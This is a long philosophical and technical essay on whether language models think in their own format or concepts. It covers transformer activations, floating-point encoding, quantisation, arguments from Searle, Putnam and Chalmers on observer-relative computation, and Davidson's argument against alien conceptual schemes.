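# Do AI systems think in a language of their own, or translate human concepts?

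## What the question asks, and what happens inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into words. People disagree about how to describe this computation. Some say an AI system thinks in a language of its own and then translates the result into English. Others say that the numbers, including the floating-point format computers store them in, are a human invention, and that a machine trained on human writing can only translate human concepts.

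Views close to both positions have appeared in print. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the lists of numbers inside its model Claude "encode Claude's thoughts". The company's announcement, quoted in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, says that models "talk in words but think in numbers". In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, the philosopher Harald Wiltsche and Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, instead stress AI's human origins. They argue that language, mathematics, logic and code let structures of thought exist outside the people who produced them, and that AI continues this. They also hold that these structures then develop independently of those people, and they do not conclude that the machine merely copies.

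### What "its own language" and "translating" can mean

The format claim is the weakest version of the idea that an AI system has "its own language". On this claim, the system's working states are in its own format rather than in sentences, just as a map is in a different format from a paragraph.

The concept claim is stronger: the system divides up the world differently from people, perhaps so differently that some of what it represents has no human word (alien content). Fabian Offert, a digital humanities scholar, leans toward this view in UC Santa Barbara's *The mind of the machine*, where he calls "the alien-ness of these systems" the interesting thing about them and points to the strange ways AI sorts images.

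The code claim is that models' writing has turned, or will turn, into something that models can use but people cannot read. This writing is the working that many models now produce before they answer (reasoning text, or chain of thought) and the messages that models send each other. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Technology Could Invent Its Own Language* reported in 2025 that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had given a warning of this kind. He said that AI thinks in English for now, so developers can follow it, but that this might stop.

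Hinton's "thinks in English" and Anthropic's "think in numbers" probably don't contradict each other. Hinton's remark fits the text a model writes while working on a problem, and Anthropic's is about the states that produce each word of that text.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A message in Morse differs from printed English only in format. A cipher is a private code that can express ordinary thoughts, and a scientist can explain a new concept in plain English.

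"Translating human concepts" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the system's concepts came from human data, or that the system first frames each thought in human words and then converts the words into numbers to work on them. Someone who learned chess from a Russian manual got her chess concepts from Russian writers, but she does not compose a Russian sentence before each move.

So the format claim and the claim of human origin can both be true, and much of the disagreement is between compatible views like these. Two conflicts remain. If the system frames every thought in words first, the numbers only transcribe those words, and it is misleading to say that the system thinks in numbers. And if human data can produce only human concepts, the concept claim is false for any model that learned from human text.

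### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses it for teaching because its architecture resembles that of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Two teaching notebooks from Calvin University, *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* and *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, show the numbers at each stage for the smallest version of GPT-2.

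A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments. A separate program splits text into these tokens. GPT-2 has a fixed set of 50,257 tokens, and the unfinished sentence "This weekend I plan to" uses five of them. Each token has a number that identifies it but carries no meaning (" go", with its leading space, is 467).

The model looks up each token in a table with one row per token and retrieves a vector, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the sentence. Each of the five positions now has a running vector, which specialists call the residual stream, and the rest of the computation consists of adding more vectors to it.

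GPT-2 in this version has 12 layers, and each layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attention is what lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "class". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line, here in slightly simpler notation:

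$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Each layer adds two vectors to the running vector, one from attention and one from the feed-forward part, so after 12 layers the running vector is the starting vector plus 24 additions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back, but the vector does no processing itself. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

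An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes one piece of input. GPT-2 produces 13 of these lists at each position, one for the input and one after each of its 12 layers. Each list has 768 numbers, so five short words produce 5 × 13 × 768 = 49,920 numbers, not counting the intermediate calculations inside the layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and in large models each list can be tens of thousands of numbers long.

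At the top, the model takes the running vector at the last position, rescales it, and compares it with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives 50,257 scores, or logits. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are probabilities that sum to one:

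$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

GPT-2 assigns a probability of 5.8 per cent to "go", 5.3 per cent to "take" and 3.9 per cent to "attend" as the next token after "This weekend I plan to". It assigns 96.4 per cent to "be" after "To be or not to". The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

Words are therefore guaranteed to appear only at the model's input and output. The running vector at layer 6 may match a word, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

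Engineers choose the number of layers and the length of the vectors, but the weights, about 124 million of them in this GPT-2, come from training. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next token of human-written text. Chatbots then go through further training on example conversations and human rankings of answers. Both sides of the dispute can cite this process, because the data come from humans but no human chose the encoding.

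### Directions

We can usually learn little from a single number in an activation, so researchers look for directions, which are lines through the space of activations along which one property varies. A made-up model with two numbers per word can illustrate this.

| Word | State | Sum of the two numbers | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| smallest | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |
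| big | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| biggest | (4, 2) | 6 | 2 |

The sum of the two numbers is 4 for the plain words and 6 for the superlatives. Neither number is enough on its own to identify a superlative, because the first is 3 for both "smallest" and "big", and the second is 2 for both "small" and "biggest". The difference between the two numbers separates "small" and "smallest" from "big" and "biggest". Superlativeness therefore lies along the direction (1, 1) and size along (1, −1). Adding (1, 1) to the state for "big" gives the state for "biggest".

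Real vectors behave like this at least sometimes. In a Calvin University example using GPT-2's table, adding "biggest" minus "big" to the vector for "small" gives a vector whose highest-scoring token is "smallest". Adding "she" minus "he" to "his" gives "her". Quanta Magazine cites the famous case of "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and compares such a table to a map rather than a dictionary. Many researchers suspect that networks hold more properties than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

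Different numbers can represent the same facts. Rotating the four points of the toy model by 45 degrees changes every entry, but a reader who also rotates the two directions recovers exactly the same facts. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's running vector, along with every matrix that interacts with it, likewise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Vehicle, content and concept

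In the toy model, the direction (1, 1) is what philosophers call a vehicle, and being a superlative is its content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) defines the vehicle as the physical or computational carrier of a state, and the content as what the state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature", a word used throughout this research, sometimes means a direction inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive mood. The format claim is about vehicles and the concept claim is about contents, so anyone who uses "feature" for both will tend to confuse the two claims.

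Engineers often use "representation" for whatever numbers lie between input and output. Millière and Buckner describe philosophers' stricter usage, in which a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the information. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The right verb is "are", though the nearest noun is singular. If some state represents whether the subject is singular or plural, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, should be able to read "plural" from it. Because the model might not use that signal, researchers also intervene by erasing or flipping it, leaving the rest alone as far as they can, and seeing whether the verb changes.

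A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a frog's nerve cell fires at flies and occasionally at bees. If the cell stands for whatever causes it to fire, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is to define what a state stands for by its function, meaning what it is supposed to respond to. Evolution can supply this function in animals, but language models did not evolve, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) counts as a difficulty for theories that rely on evolutionary history alone. On Millière and Buckner's account, learning supplies the function instead. A representation, then, is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it.

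A concept is a way of sorting things that a system reuses across many situations and inferences, so it is more than one such state. Concepts also differ from the facts they make up. Williams and colleagues distinguish representations of objects, properties and relations from representations of whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. This matters for the concept claim because a model could use only concepts that everybody has and still arrive at a fact that no person has ever stated.

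### What counts as thinking

Some philosophers hold that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, which presupposes beliefs. Others require only structured steps between internal states that carry over to new cases. The dispute about language needs only a minimal definition of thinking, as the series of internal steps that leads from a problem to its answer. If a model reads "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" and a series of internal states leads from there to "sister", that series counts as thinking. A pocket calculator also thinks by this definition, but anyone who finds that absurd can substitute "computing" without changing the three claims.

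Whether a model experiences anything during these steps is a separate question. Arguments about consciousness concern issues such as whether the architecture has feedback loops or whether a mind needs a living body, and settling them would not show which concepts a model uses.

### What evidence could show

The claim about format needs little experiment, since the architecture shows that the states between a language model's input and output are vectors. People can still argue about whether a format designed by engineers counts as the machine's own. Researchers can investigate whether the model puts its thoughts into words first by checking which tokens its running vector resembles at each layer. Even a clear match would need careful interpretation, because a vector close to the one for "big" might represent the English word or the concept of bigness.

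Probes and interventions can show that a model has and uses a human concept, but they cannot show that it has no other concepts, because a probe can find only a property that a researcher has already named. People and models may also make similar similarity judgements, but we would expect this both if the model had absorbed human distinctions from human text and if both had found the same structure in the world. A system that relies on a distinction that experts lacked would be direct evidence for the concept claim, and stronger evidence if the system learned with little human data. If the experts can then learn the distinction, it was new to people but not beyond their understanding. Methods that turn activations into sentences can help test whether a model has content that people cannot understand, since each state they render correctly in English is one fewer candidate for such content.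 It is hard to tell whether a rendering is correct, however, because a fluent description can be false.

The evidence for the code claim is the text that models write. Strange words in a model's reasoning text are a reason to look closer, but they may be noise. Researchers have to show that the strange text carries information that a model later uses, for instance by deleting or paraphrasing it and checking whether the answers get worse.

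## Are floating-point numbers a human concept the machine must think in?

The numbers in an activation are stored in floating point, the format computers normally use for numbers that need not be whole. It works like scientific notation, but with powers of two instead of ten. The IEEE, an engineers' association, published the standard version, IEEE 754, in 1985, and most chips follow it or a shortened variant. So people wrote the rules for the numbers a language model computes with, and one argument that the machine has no terms of its own starts from that fact.

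### How a computer stores 0.1

In the 32-bit version one bit gives the sign, eight bits give the power of two and 23 bits give a fraction. For 0.1 the bits are these:

| Field | Bits | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | Positive |
| Exponent | 01111011 | 123; subtracting the standard offset of 127 gives −4 |
| Fraction | 10011001100110011001101 | 5,033,165; dividing by 2²³ and adding 1 gives about 1.6 |

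The stored value is therefore

$$\left(1+\frac{5033165}{2^{23}}\right)\times 2^{-4} = 0.100000001490116119384765625$$

The closest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.1 is slightly more than 0.1, which has no finite expansion in base two, just as a third has none in base ten. The next number down, about 0.099999994, is further off. Programmers sometimes notice the discrepancy. In an old exchange titled *Floating point puzzle*, a short C program divides 1 by 10 and prints 0.10000000149011612.

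The same 32 bits are 1,036,831,949 when read as a whole number and "=ÌÌÍ" when read as four characters in Latin-1, an older text encoding. The bits in memory don't change between these readings, and the web tool *IEEE-754 Floating Point Converter* describes the step from number to bit pattern as "just a reinterpretation of the same data". In practice, the reading depends on where the program sends the bits. If it sends them to the circuit for whole numbers and adds 1, the result is about 0.100000009 when read again as a floating-point number.

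### The argument that the medium is human

People defined the real numbers. Engineers chose which of them a chip can store and how to encode them, then built circuits that follow the encoding. Everything a language model does between its input and its output happens in that encoding. The argument is that the machine therefore works only in human concepts.

Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) comes close to making this argument directly about AI. He writes that engineers implement a neural network's vectors, which are often described as continuous, as sequences of floating-point numbers, each a discrete symbol from a finite alphabet such as IEEE 754. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, but the paper does not reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

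He argues that the alphabet comes from a being with experience, whom he calls the mapmaker, and not from physics. A transistor may settle at 5 volts without anyone's help, which he calls discretisation. Counting a whole range of voltages as the symbol 1 is a further step, called alphabetisation, which he holds only the mapmaker can take. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the chip, but it doesn't affect the computation, because the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol.

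His main conclusion is that running a program cannot produce consciousness, which is a separate matter, but he also denies that a network has concepts. He says an algorithm may find the region of its vector space where the red things lie, but unless something experiences red, this is only a dense region.

This reasoning depends very little on the floating-point format. Lerchner writes that the gap would remain on fully analogue chips, and he applies the same analysis to a clock, whose hands mean three o'clock only to somebody who reads them that way. So the claim that the number format is human is separate from the claim that all computation needs an interpreter, and it is much easier to test.

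### From the format to what it represents

The argument's premises are nearly true, except that a chip does not work with the real numbers. Thirty-two bits allow only 4,294,967,296 patterns, and the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the values grow. Above 16,777,216, the format has no odd numbers. If a program starts at 16,777,216 and adds 1 twice, it ends up where it started, because each sum rounds back down. It gets 16,777,218 if it adds the two ones together first. With real numbers, both methods give the same result. People designed this arithmetic too, so the exception doesn't defeat the argument, but saying that the machine computes with our concept of number is already imprecise.

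The main problem with the argument is that it infers the terms a machine thinks in from the way its numbers are encoded. IEEE 754 specifies which number a bit pattern stands for, but not what, if anything, that number represents. The same stored 0.1 could be the brightness of a pixel, a price in pounds, or one of 768 entries in a state that represents a plural subject. Even a model adding 36 and 59 need not store the 36 as the single value 36.0.

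A resting neuron sits at roughly −70 millivolts. The volt is a human unit, but nobody concludes that a mouse thinks about voltage or gets its concepts from physicists. The comparison with floating-point numbers is imperfect, because neurons existed before anyone defined the volt, whereas engineers built the chip to fit the floating-point standard. The numbers are therefore part of the chip's design as well as our description of it.

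But designing a number format doesn't determine what the numbers represent. In a spreadsheet, engineers choose the format, and the person who fills in the sheet decides that a certain cell holds the rent. In the middle layers of a trained network, nobody decides what the states represent, so researchers have to find out after training.

Philosophers' accounts of representation also leave out the number format. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys five conditions for representation: an internal state should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and come from some process of selection. It argues that language models meet all five. Whether or not that is right, a state could meet or fail each condition in any number format.

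Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. They gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board. A probe trained on the model's activations could still predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The activations were ordinary floating-point numbers, and IEEE 754, the standard that defines their format, has no code for a black disc on D3. Othello is a human game, so one can still call "black disc on D3" a human concept, but the model got it from the lists of moves, not from the number format.

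### Same behaviour, different numbers

If a network's content depended on particular bit patterns, changing those patterns should disrupt it. Engineers routinely change them. They usually run large models in 16-bit formats, and in one of these, bfloat16, 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625. To save memory, they often quantise a finished network, storing each number in only 8 or 4 bits.

Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so the program stores small whole numbers together with a scale that a group of weights shares. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.10, −0.33, 0.52 and −0.70 become 1, −3, 5 and −7. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7. The weight 0.10, which took up 32 bits in the example above, is now stored as 0001.

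*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy Llama 3.1 models lose when their numbers are stored in fewer bits, using more than half a million evaluations. Converting both weights and activations to 8-bit floating-point numbers caused effectively no loss. Converting both to 8-bit whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent, and converting only the weights to 4 bits gave about the same accuracy as 8-bit whole numbers.

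Average performance can stay the same even when answers to individual prompts change, and coarser rounding reduces performance more. Quantisation replaces one human encoding with another but roughly preserves the values. It is good evidence that a model's abilities do not depend on the IEEE 754 bit patterns, but it can't show that they are independent of the values.

Rotation changes the numbers themselves, and a little algebra shows why the model's behaviour survives it. Suppose the next step of a network multiplies an activation *h* by a table of weights *W*. A rotation *R* has the convenient property that its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) undoes it. So an engineer can rotate the activation and build the reverse rotation into the next weights:

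$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = W(R^\top R)h = Wh$$

In the toy model of word size, the state for "biggest" was (4, 2), and adding the two entries gave its superlativeness, 6. Adding the entries is the same as applying the weights (1, 1). Now take the rotation

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

It turns the state into (0.8, 4.4) and the weights into (−0.2, 1.4). All four numbers have changed, but the output is still 6 (−0.2 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 4.4), apart from tiny rounding errors on a real chip. Behaviour alone therefore cannot single out one list of numbers as the correct one.

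Rotating a vector and later undoing the rotation can change the result if the network applies a function to each entry separately in between, as transformers do in their feed-forward layers. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero and leaves positive ones alone. (GPT-2 uses a smoother variant.) ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we rotate first, (3, −1) becomes (2.6, 1.8). Both entries are positive, so ReLU does nothing, and undoing the rotation gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

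The activation function makes individual entries matter inside the feed-forward part in a way that they don't in the running vector. But it doesn't determine what each entry is used for, because an engineer can reorder the entries, and the next weights to match, without changing the output.

The rescaling step before each part of a layer also complicates rotation. Dividing a vector by its length still works, since rotation preserves length, but multiplying each entry by its own learned factor does not. Engineers therefore merge those factors into the next weights first. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) does this and combines rotation with quantisation. Trained models tend to have a few entries with extreme values, which 4-bit codes represent poorly, and rotation spreads these extremes over many entries. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, rotated and with its weights and activations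 cut to 4 bits, kept 99 per cent of its performance on tasks for which it had been given no examples. Rotation would not help if the choice of axes made no practical difference in trained networks, but the model still performed nearly as well with different numbers in a different format.

### Does a chip compute at all without an observer?

All of this assumes that a chip computes, and that there is a fact about what it computes. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, denies this. Textbooks define a computer by its operations on 0s and 1s, but he argues that the machine contains only physical states that somebody has decided to treat as 0 and 1. These might be 4 volts and 7 volts or, in an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Block, the states of gates worked by cats, mice and cheese.

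Searle compares computers with carburettors. Both can be made of different materials, but a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody says you can make one out of pigeons. A computer doesn't have to produce any particular physical effect. He concludes that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". An object in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it would not function as a chair until someone used it as one. His most famous illustration is the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so by the textbook definition the wall is running WordStar.

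*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) gives a smaller example, a gate with two inputs that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts does. Likewise, if we swap 0 and 1 when reading the 32 bits of the stored 0.1, the IEEE rules give about −44.8.

In 1988, Hilary Putnam had produced something closer to a proof, which Chalmers (1996) sets out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before attacking it. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its surroundings act on it constantly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Its history can be divided into seven one-minute stages, *s*₁ to *s*₇, and matched to a simple machine that alternates between two states, ABABABA. If A is defined as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes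 through ABABABA. The same method works for any machine that takes no input. Putnam, who had done much to popularise the idea that the mind is a kind of program, took this to show that the idea was wrong.

If Searle is right, the chip contains only voltages, and the floating-point numbers exist only for the engineers who interpret them. The machine would then have neither concepts of its own nor borrowed human ones. This would undermine both the human-medium argument and the claim that AI thinks in its own language, since both require a fact about which concepts the machine uses internally.

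Chalmers thinks Putnam's construction leaves out most of what it takes to run a program. The rock went from A to B this time, but it might have done something else if the weather had been a little different. A program's rules also cover states that never come up in a particular run, so a system implements the program only if it would make the right move from any of its states, however it got there.

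Chalmers then weakens his own reply. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set passes this stricter test for every machine that takes no input. He accepts this result and attributes it to such machines having almost no structure. Adding input helps, but not enough. For example, a device that always prints zero, but has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, also counts as running a program that checks whether each input is prime and then prints zero regardless.

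His solution is to describe a machine's state as a list of parts, each in its own physical region, and to require that the parts can vary independently and still affect one another as the program specifies. Very few physical systems will satisfy this for a complex program. A wall that ran GPT-2 would have to respond correctly to about 3 × 10²³ different five-token prompts, with 768 separately adjustable entries at each position in each layer.

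A computer running GPT-2 can do this. When researchers flip the signal for "plural" in an activation and watch the verb change, they are testing the kind of conditional Chalmers has in mind.

Bishop's 2002 rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes the appeal to what a system would have done. Chalmers mentions a similar worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Cutting a connection in a part of the system that is currently idle changes what the system would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the system is experiencing now. This argument has some force for experience. It matters less for representation, because most of our evidence that a system uses a state is what that state would do in other circumstances.

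The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, whose view Lerchner describes and rejects, tries to define computation without reference to an observer. He defines it as the manipulation of digits, whatever they represent. Digits are physical states that the system responds to differently because of how it is organised. On this view, Bishop and Nasuto's gate does the same thing under both readings. It gives a high output when both inputs are high and a low output otherwise, and "AND" and "OR" are two labels for that behaviour.

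Lerchner answers that a mechanism cannot determine its own alphabet. The same sequence of voltages could be a melody, that melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Bishop and Nasuto give a similar example in which a chess program controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. But Piccinini can accept these examples, since he never claimed that the mechanism determines what the digits represent.

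His harder problem is how to group the voltages. Suppose a gate has three levels and gives a high output for two high inputs, a low output for two low inputs, and a middling output otherwise. It computes AND if we group "middling" with "low", but OR if we group it with "high", so the choice of grouping changes more than the labels. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has argued that one system can implement several automata at once, and that this undermines the idea that implementing the right one is enough for having a mind.

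An actual chip leaves less room for reinterpretation. The next transistor gives the same output for all voltages within a certain range, whether or not anyone has declared them the same symbol. Bishop and Nasuto concede that the number of consistent readings shrinks as a system grows more complex, though they insist that it never becomes independent of a choice of threshold. That seems right, and it leaves what a chip computes partly open to interpretation, but much less so than the claim that a wall runs WordStar would require.

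Frances Egan, another philosopher of cognitive science, distinguishes two kinds of content. Mathematical content is the function a mechanism computes, and cognitive content is what the computation is about in a particular setting. For example, a stage of the visual system might compute a smoothing function, and that description would be true in any environment. Whether the stage detects the edges of objects depends on the environment the eye is looking at. In a language model, 0.1 and vector multiplication belong to the mathematical content, and "the subject is plural" belongs to the cognitive content.

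Egan gives little support to the view that machines have meanings of their own, because she treats cognitive content as partly a gloss that theorists add for their own purposes. Her mathematical content is also in dispute. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* repeats a charge from the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that she mistakes the computational model for the system it describes, which she denies. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* likewise argues that computational models of the nervous system are no evidence that nervous systems compute. If so, the numbers in a theory of the brain belong to the theorist. Few people would conclude from this that brains lack concepts, so the human origin of the numbers isn't enough to show that a chip lacks them either.

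Lerchner also argues that concepts require experience. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply to his paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that the mapmaker is part of the brain, and that Lerchner doesn't show why an artificial system could not contain one. It also quotes a critic, Alex Bogdan, who thinks that building experience into the definition of a concept "risks deciding the issue by definition". Bogdan's complaint is fair under the definition used here, on which a concept is a reusable way of sorting things. Someone who prefers Lerchner's definition will deny that any current AI has concepts, including human ones.

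Lerchner also argues that meaning has no causal effect in a machine, because a gate switches when the voltage crosses a threshold and would do so even if the symbol referred to nothing. One could say much the same of a neuron, which fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to the brain because the brain's concepts are themselves physical states of a living body, so this argument too depends on his account of experience. He grants that a robot's sensors and motors can tie its internal symbols to things in the world. He doesn't think this would give the robot experience, but such a tie is most of what one needs to settle whose concepts a machine uses.

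### What survives of the argument

Engineers' choices limit what a network can represent and make some encodings easier than others. If two states differ by less than the gap between neighbouring numbers, the network cannot distinguish them. In the 4-bit example, −0.33 and −0.30 became the same weight. The length of a vector limits how many properties it can hold without interference, and functions such as ReLU make it convenient to align some properties with single entries. These choices shape the machine's format, much as skull size and the speed of nerve impulses shape ours.

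The observer arguments also show that nobody can read a computation off a chip without deciding which physical differences to ignore, and a chip's makers usually decide that in advance. This point is more useful for denying that machines think at all than for claiming that they think in human concepts.

That person could make a better argument from the training data. People sort the world into kinds when they write, and training a model to predict their writing rewards it for learning the same distinctions. This would be true even if the chips used a number system no person had ever thought of.

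## What would count as having a conceptual scheme of one's own?

A network that learns people's distinctions from their writing might also form distinctions that people don't make. A conceptual scheme, as philosophers use the term, is the whole set of concepts a thinker uses to divide up the world. Philosophers argued about whether two thinkers could have different schemes long before language models existed. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, gave the best-known argument against the idea in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974).

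### Davidson's argument from translation

Davidson was answering people such as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Whorf held that the metaphysics of the Hopi language is too foreign to be calibrated with English, and Kuhn wrote that scientists working in different traditions live in different worlds. Davidson points out that Whorf uses English to explain his Hopi sentences and that Kuhn describes the old science in modern terms, so the differences they describe may be large but aren't total.

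He then ties schemes to languages. If we can translate two languages into each other, their speakers share a scheme, so speakers have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. The failure is total if no significant range of sentences translates, and partial if some sentences translate and others don't.

Davidson believes that any evidence that we cannot translate any of a creature's activity would also be evidence that the creature isn't speaking, but he thinks this claim needs an argument. He considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Our only evidence that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian would be our own translation of what the Saturnian told us, and we would start to wonder whether that translation was right.

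So he looks for a mark of language that doesn't depend on translation. Perhaps a scheme is whatever organises the world. But a person organises a closet by arranging the things in it, and if two languages arrange the same shoes and shirts, we can start translating from those. Perhaps, instead, a scheme is whatever fits experience. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so a rival scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Here he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to deliver a statement like this for every sentence:

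"Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence quoted on the left. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. If he is right, we cannot identify a rival scheme as one that is "true but untranslatable".

Davidson's example of partial failure involves two kinds of sailing boat that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyes and a clear view, you will probably decide that he means a ketch. Interpreters always have to work out beliefs and meanings together, and Davidson thinks they can begin only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things (the principle of charity). He takes the general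 approach from W. V. Quine, who argued that incompatible translations can fit all the evidence. When others still seem to think differently from us, no evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

Davidson says that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme. His argument is therefore as much a problem for the claim that AI works entirely inside the human scheme as for the claim that it has its own.

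Critics have often replied that Davidson confuses what we could recognise with what could exist. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could never understand much of physics, though it would still be true. If one of them used Davidson's argument to show that there were no concepts beyond his own, he would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason why other beings could not have concepts beyond our understanding, just as we have concepts beyond theirs.

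Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected to the emphasis on translation. A historian can learn what eighteenth-century chemists meant by "phlogiston", the substance they thought burning things gave off, by learning their theory, although modern chemistry has no equivalent term. The historian has learned a second language without translating it into the first, which shows that people can acquire a concept their own vocabulary lacks. This is a weaker objection to Davidson's claim about total failure of translation, because the historian then explains phlogiston in English.

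Davidson also allows that one language may contain a predicate that no predicate in another language matches. We can recognise the gap because the languages are alike in most other respects. So his argument is against the idea of an AI system whose content is entirely foreign to us, and it does not exclude a system with some content that no human word expresses.

### Alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that AI systems could have contents that people lack, and that we could still find ways to communicate with such systems. Many systems need familiar contents because people build them to answer human questions. For example, a medical system's output is supposed to mean that a tumour is malignant or benign.

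Their main example of unfamiliar content begins with a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system the community's medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, court rulings, social media activity and traffic data. The system picks out one factor as crucial and gives some examples of it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undetected disease that only needs a name. Or it might cut across "disease", "violence" and all our other categories, so that people would find it hard to say even what sort of thing they were looking for.

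People would still know that the system sorts cases into those that have the factor and those that don't. Its output therefore works like a predicate, which people might learn from examples.

This help is missing in Cappelen and Dever's other example, a map-making AI that may redesign its own methods. It might combine distance, time and political relations in a single layout, and use symbols that have meaning only in relation to all the others. Eventually, people might not recognise the result as a map. Even output in grammatical English isn't guaranteed to have familiar content. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a credit system prints "Lucie is high risk", we still need a reason to think the output means that Lucie is high risk.

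They give two answers to Davidson. An interpreter might recognise an activity as intelligent sorting and still find no human category that groups things the same way. And Davidson's method may not apply to an AI system at all, because it works by assigning beliefs and desires, which the system may not have.

The case of the falling lifespans needs neither answer, because we already talk about patients, birds and weather, and Davidson accepts local gaps such as a missing predicate for them. The map-maker does conflict with Davidson's view. He would ask what makes its drawings maps if nobody can say what any part of them stands for.

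One possible reply is that the way something is used can show that it represents before anyone can translate it. Suppose a delivery robot steers by these maps. If engineers alter one mark and the robot goes to the wrong street, and the change has related effects on other journeys, the mark functions as a representation. The engineers can discover this without translating the map, though they do need to describe the streets in their own words. This gives Davidson part of what he asked for, a test that doesn't depend on translation, but it tests only for representation, and language requires more than that.

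Cappelen and Dever agree that some test is needed. They imagine a man who says that his pet rock is telling him it is snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. To explain what is wrong with this, they compare meaning to a recession. Creatures who barter and have no banks or wages could still have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but a recession could not consist of everybody needing a haircut. Likewise, the facts that give an AI system's states their content could be quite unlike those that give our words meaning, but they would have to support the same kind of explanation, for example of why the system acts well or badly.

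They propose two kinds of strategy for communication, bridging and integration. To bridge a gap, people find a content of their own that is close enough to the foreign one, either because it is similar or because it captures part of it, as a description captures part of a painting. If they can't find one, they look for a content with a related role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, but someone who used only statements could treat every "ouch" as "I am in pain" and follow most of what was going on.

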